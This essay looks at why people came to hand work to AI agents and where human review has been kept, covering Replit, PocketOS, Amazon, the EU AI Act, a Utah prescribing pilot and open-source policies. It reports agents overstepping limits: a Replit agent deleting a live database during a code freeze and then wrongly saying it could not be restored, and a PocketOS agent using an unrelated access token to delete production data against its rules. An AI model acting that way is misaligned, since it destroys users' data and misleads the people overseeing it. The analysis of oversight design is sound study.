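The writer Gwern Branwen predicted the shift in 2016. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal to make AI safer by building only "tool AIs", which give answers and leave every action to a person. Branwen argues that people will prefer agents to tool AIs unless the agents are considerably worse, because people want results more than advice.

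Branwen also argued that the person in the loop becomes the bottleneck. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes and a programmer checks it in ten, an agent that worked instantly would only halve the total time. Any further saving would have to come from spending less time on checking. Agents can also learn more efficiently by choosing what data to collect.

Branwen used chess as an example of the whole sequence from assistant to agent. When people first partnered with chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and eventually they did little beyond preparing openings. They gave up control because the programs had become better than they were, not because using them as assistants had led people to accept it.

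The essay does contain one part of the on-ramp hypothesis. Branwen expected that the more people used or trusted a tool AI, the less they would check its answers before acting on them. But the economic argument would hold even if every user stayed vigilant, because careful checking takes time.

Employers wanted to save labour. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, 53% of leaders said productivity had to increase, while 80% of workers and leaders said they lacked the time or energy to do their work. Coding agents also stopped showing routine permission prompts, which fits Branwen's argument. Email fits it less well, because agents still usually ask before sending a message, though Branwen allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

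### Companies changed the defaults

A new default can increase delegation without changing anyone's mind, as Anthropic's switch to auto mode may have done.

Cursor provides an earlier example. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz, who works for the company, summarises research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. After Cursor made its agent the default mode, companies already using the product merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend at companies that weren't. According to LeadDev, the result is based on 24 organisations that used Cursor.

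The increase suggests that many people used the new default. But it measures output, not how much autonomy anyone accepted. All of the companies that got the default had also used Cursor before, so the increase can't separate the effect of the default from that of earlier experience.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect if each explanation worked alone.

| Explanation | When delegation grows | Who starts first | What happens when a better model comes out |
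|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with assistants | Gradually, as people use assistants | The heaviest users of assistants | Little change |
| More capable models | Once agents can finish the job | People whose tasks suit the models, whatever their history | A jump |
| Savings in labour | Once an agent and the checking cost less than doing the work by hand | Those with the most work to save | A rise, if the model lowers the cost |
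| Changed defaults | Straight after the change | Whoever gets the new setting | Nothing, unless the setting changes too |
| New users who skipped assistants | As agents reach new audiences | People with little assistant experience | Little change |
| Colleagues' example | Team by team | People whose colleagues already use agents | Little change |

The cluster of agent launches in early 2025 suggests that more capable models best explain the timing of the shift. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller. Growing comfort with assistants could still have sped up adoption once models were capable enough.

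Programmers started using agents first, but this is less useful for choosing between the explanations, because most of them predict it. Programmers had used assistants the longest, tests could check much of their work automatically, and their time was expensive.

Codex allows a better comparison because OpenAI made it available to very different groups of people. Johnston and colleagues report that in June 2026, 17.3% of people who used ChatGPT or Codex through an organisation's account had used Codex in the previous four weeks. The share was under 1% for people with individual accounts and nearly 100% for OpenAI's staff. They argue that if only the model's capability mattered, uptake would be similar wherever the same model was available.

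That is a good objection to capability as the sole explanation, but the low share among individual users, nearly all of whom were using ChatGPT, is also hard to reconcile with the on-ramp hypothesis. The difference between the groups probably has more to do with the work people do and whether an employer gives them training and access to the right files.

The evidence on model releases is inconclusive. Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each release, but users' growing experience and a changing mix of users could explain this equally well. Either could also explain the higher auto-approval rates among experienced users.

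Better models probably determined when people could delegate, while employers, colleagues and default settings strongly influenced who delegated and how closely they supervised. Experience with assistants also seems to have encouraged people to try agents, but acceptance would probably not have come much later without it. People don't always need an intermediate stage. Waymo's passengers, for example, accepted driverless cars without first having to supervise them.

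Assistants may have mattered more to the companies that sold them than to their users. Subscriptions brought in money while the models improved, and gave each company a large audience for its agents. Without assistants, agents might well have arrived later, but because the companies would have been slower to release them, not because the public would have been reluctant to use them.

### Did assistants teach caution instead?

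Assistants' mistakes and the companies' advice to check the output could also have slowed delegation. Wheeler and colleagues describe earlier research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still did better than humans. Someone who caught ChatGPT inventing a reference in 2023 might be slower to let an agent answer their email in 2026.

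Some evidence suggests that people who used assistants were cautious about delegating. In 74% of the answers that Choudhuri and colleagues analysed, developers either required their approval before AI's work took effect or gave AI a smaller role. One developer wanted to "remain a code-reviewer for my AI-generated code". Claude's longest-standing chat users were also less likely than newer ones to hand over a task with little discussion. The lower retention among Microsoft's Copilot users may also reflect caution, but a preference for the familiar tool explains it equally well.

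Programmers reviewed code before they had assistants, so they may not have learned the habit from Copilot. The developers with the most AI experience also accepted more autonomy, when they should have accepted the least if assistants mainly taught caution. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how AI should do a task. Only 8.8% of their answers included an explicit request to keep control through review, approval or a final say, while 48% included a request for AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Some people may not have mentioned control because they assumed they would be able to check the AI's work.

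Experience may make people both more willing to hand over work and more particular about the conditions. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. Developers who ask for these safeguards want to be able to contain mistakes, which isn't the same as refusing to delegate.

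### Studies that could settle it

The best test would randomly assign experience with assistants. Researchers could recruit people who had never regularly used one and give half of them a chatbot for three months. Everyone would then get the same agent, randomly set either to ask before each action or to auto-approve its actions. After another month, the researchers would compare how much people delegated, which setting they were using, and how many planted mistakes they caught.

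If the on-ramp hypothesis is right, the people who had the chatbot would delegate more under either setting. If defaults matter most, people would mostly keep the setting they were given, whether or not they had used the chatbot. If using a chatbot teaches people to check, the chatbot group would catch more mistakes. The study would need about 360 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% and 40% of people choosing auto-approve.

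No published study seems to have tested whether using assistants leads people to accept agents, though some come close. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the decisions that AI advisers made, then chose which adviser, if any, to use for advice, for drafting a message or for acting on their behalf. Researchers could adapt it by varying how long people use an adviser before they choose. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 students who were new to agents that can send emails and run commands, but all of them had used ChatGPT, so they could not be compared with students who had never used an assistant.

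The main difficulty is finding a comparison group of people who have not used AI assistants. Choudhuri and colleagues excluded the 24 developers who reported no AI experience, and Wheeler and colleagues recruited only people who had used AI. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so people who have never tried a chatbot are increasingly rare. They may also distrust agents for the same reasons they avoided assistants.

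Employers could provide a more practical test. Some companies may have blocked chatbots for security reasons and later introduced an approved agent, so researchers could compare their staff with people in similar jobs who had used assistants for years. Microsoft could run a simpler test with the engineers it has already studied. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recorded who opened the command-line agent and how often, and adding each engineer's permission settings would show whether the earlier Copilot users also let the agent do more without asking.

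## Where has human review been kept or brought back?

Some companies brought back human review after an agent did serious damage, and courts, regulators and open-source projects still insist on it. After the best-documented incidents, though, companies relied more on limiting what an agent could destroy than on having people approve its actions.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building with it for nine days. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data was real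 but the app was a demo.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce the freeze. The app also used the same database for testing and for live data, so a failed experiment could destroy customers' records.

The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). A user who relied on the agent's account might have given up.

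Within three days, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced separate databases for testing and live use, better tools for undoing changes, and a mode in which the agent could only plan. Replit (2025) released the planning mode on 5 September.

Replit has kept this separation. By December 2026, according to its *Development and production*, the agent could read a copy of the live database but not change the live database. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, so a person can catch a mistake before it reaches customers. But Replit tells users that they need no technical knowledge, and many may not understand the changes they are approving. They can at least test the app on a temporary copy first.

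Plan review is less strict. Replit now often makes a plan without being asked, but the agent waits for approval before building only if the user tells it to. SaaStr had already pointed out that a planning mode would not enforce a freeze.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it hit a login problem. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

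Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so the case is limited evidence about permission prompts. It does show that written rules are a weak safeguard, since they failed here, as Lemkin's freeze had.

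PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data.

Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions ordered by software took effect at once. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour window now covered both. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. A compulsory confirmation would presumably also have delayed customers' scripts that expect commands to run immediately.

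An undo window adds no work for a user who meant to delete something, and it works even if nobody reads a prompt. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. If an agent deletes an archive at six on a Friday evening and nobody needs it over the weekend, the window closes at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

### Did Amazon tighten its sign-off?

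Amazon added a human check after an incident with its coding agent, Kiro, though it disputes most of the story. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relies on the Financial Times, describes a 13-hour outage and says that Kiro had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review its changes.

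Amazon blamed the outage on user error, specifically misconfigured permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one region. But Amazon added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access".

This is good evidence that a human check came back, because Amazon confirmed it while trying to play down the incident. The check's scope is less clear. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes it as peer review of AI-generated changes. Amazon's description is broader because it doesn't mention AI. But the check it describes may be weaker, since a colleague who approves access to a live system may not review each change made afterward.

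The reports of a stricter rule at Amazon in March 2026 are much less firm. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week, including one that lasted six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

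Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

Both accounts could be accurate if Amazon added approvals for every change to critical systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, or if Treadwell's plan never took effect. Until better evidence appears, the peer review for production access can be treated as a real change, but the special sign-off for AI-assisted code is still disputed.

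It is also unclear whether Amazon would keep such a rule for long. In October it published a memo to its engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In the memo, Amazon tells them to judge their work by long-term outcomes. It chose not to define good practice with AI because it thought any definition would probably look outdated within a year.

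### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse it in a particular case, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

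The law does not generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border work can be exempt. For other high-risk systems, it may be enough for a person to monitor the results and be able to reverse them. This gives people more control than an off-switch does, but less than approving each decision beforehand.

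The duty has also not started. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The start date for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

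Most office and coding agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose rather than by how independently they work. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. That list covers an agent that ranks job applicants, even if a manager reads every ranking, but not one that rewrites an online shop's code overnight with little or no supervision.

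Within the areas the Act lists, a system that only prepares material for a person's assessment can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. This gives companies some reason to leave the decision to a person. But a company whose agent manages calendars or merges code has no such reason, so Article 14 is weak evidence that human review will persist in the products where delegation has grown fastest.

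### A doctor who steps back on schedule

Utah has approved a plan for reducing human review in stages. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

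Assuming that the doctor recognises every serious mistake, the last column of the table gives the highest rate of such mistakes that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence, if the doctor had found none by the end of that stage.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
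| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The doctor stops approving prescriptions in advance after the first 100, though even 100 flawless prescriptions would not show that the AI is very reliable. The next 400 reviews provide much better evidence, but by the time a doctor finds a mistake, the patient may already be using the cream. That is probably acceptable for acne, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for heart medicine.

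Weekly samples can miss a problem for weeks. If the doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions contain a serious mistake, each sample has about an 18% chance of including one. The doctor would then find a mistake about once every five or six weeks.

Utah's pilot is only partly a counterexample to the shift towards delegation, since it is meant to end with an AI prescribing mostly by itself. But the plan set out in advance how much checking each stage needs, and a doctor still does some checking in the final stage. Anthropic, by contrast, did not require anyone to keep checking a sample of the approved commands when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

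### Open-source projects want a person to answer for the code

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have a practical reason to insist on human review. An agent can write a pull request in minutes, but if the contributor doesn't check it first, a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is useless.

LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use AI but requires them to review what it produces before asking anyone else to. Contributors must be able to answer questions about their code, and the policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. The Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit code. A person must add it and take responsibility for the whole contribution. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned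 AI-generated contributions altogether in 2024.

Maintainers can partly enforce a rule that contributors must understand the code they submit, because maintainers decide what to merge. They can't see whether a contributor read the code, but they can ask why a function works as it does and close the pull request if the answer is poor. A contributor could have an AI write that answer too, though. Gentoo's ban on AI-generated contributions is also hard to enforce, because contributors can choose not to disclose that they used AI.

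These policies show that the norm persists among people who have to deal with bad contributions, but not that it persists elsewhere. A company that pays for an agent and owns the code may decide that the savings justify a few more bugs, and it can change its review rules at any time.

### Lawyers still have to read the brief

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge held the lawyers to their existing duty to make sure their filings were accurate, but did not object to lawyers using AI.

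This duty is firmer than any product's default setting because it is older than the technology, applies whichever tool the lawyer uses, and can't be waived by a software company. But it doesn't always require lawyers to read everything. The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to go through them all by hand if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set. Utah's pilot takes a similar approach, with closer checking at first and less once there is some evidence that the AI works.

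Penalties have not made every lawyer careful. Courts have kept finding invented citations in filings since the 2023 case. But those cases involve only the lawyers who got caught, so they can't show how many others check their citations for fear of a fine.

### Checking the work or taking the blame

When a person signs off on work, it can mean that they checked it for mistakes, or only that they are responsible for any mistakes in it. LLVM's rule that contributors review their code is mainly about checking, while the Linux sign-off is mainly about responsibility. A reviewer needs time, enough information to judge the work and the power to reject it in order to check it properly, but a company can make someone responsible without giving them any of these.

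The best argument for human review is that it can prevent harm that can't be repaired by assigning blame afterward. PocketOS's customers needed their bookings on Saturday morning, and finding out who was at fault would not have restored them. A second person who saw the command and knew that the volume held live data would very probably have stopped it.

But people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly soon do it badly, according to Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon. Hembree (2026) reports his view in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* and notes that Amazon, which sells AI services, would profit if customers dropped such approvals. Still, Brandwine's claim fits the evidence on permission prompts. It is also compatible with Amazon's peer review for production access, if engineers request access rarely enough for a colleague to consider each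 request properly.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record whom it acted for, and an engineer whose agent causes an outage is responsible for it. The best argument for this approach is that it affects decisions people make before the agent starts. An engineer who will have to explain an outage has a reason to give the agent narrow permissions, keep separate backups and choose suitable tasks, and those precautions still work when the agent takes a thousand actions unsupervised.

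But this works only if the responsible person could have prevented the damage. Hembree notes that IBM has warned of "liability laundering", in which a nominal human reviewer takes the blame for a system's failures. Quinn similarly criticizes Amazon, which laid off thousands of employees, pressed the rest to use AI tools and then blamed people when things went wrong. Copilot Cowork's users are in a weaker position than Amazon's engineers, because Microsoft holds them responsible for what Copilot does but they can't redesign its safeguards.

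Responsibility does the most good when it falls on whoever can change the system. Lemkin could not make the agent follow an instruction, even by repeating it eleven times. After Replit separated the databases, the safety of the live data no longer depended on the agent following instructions or on Lemkin watching it.
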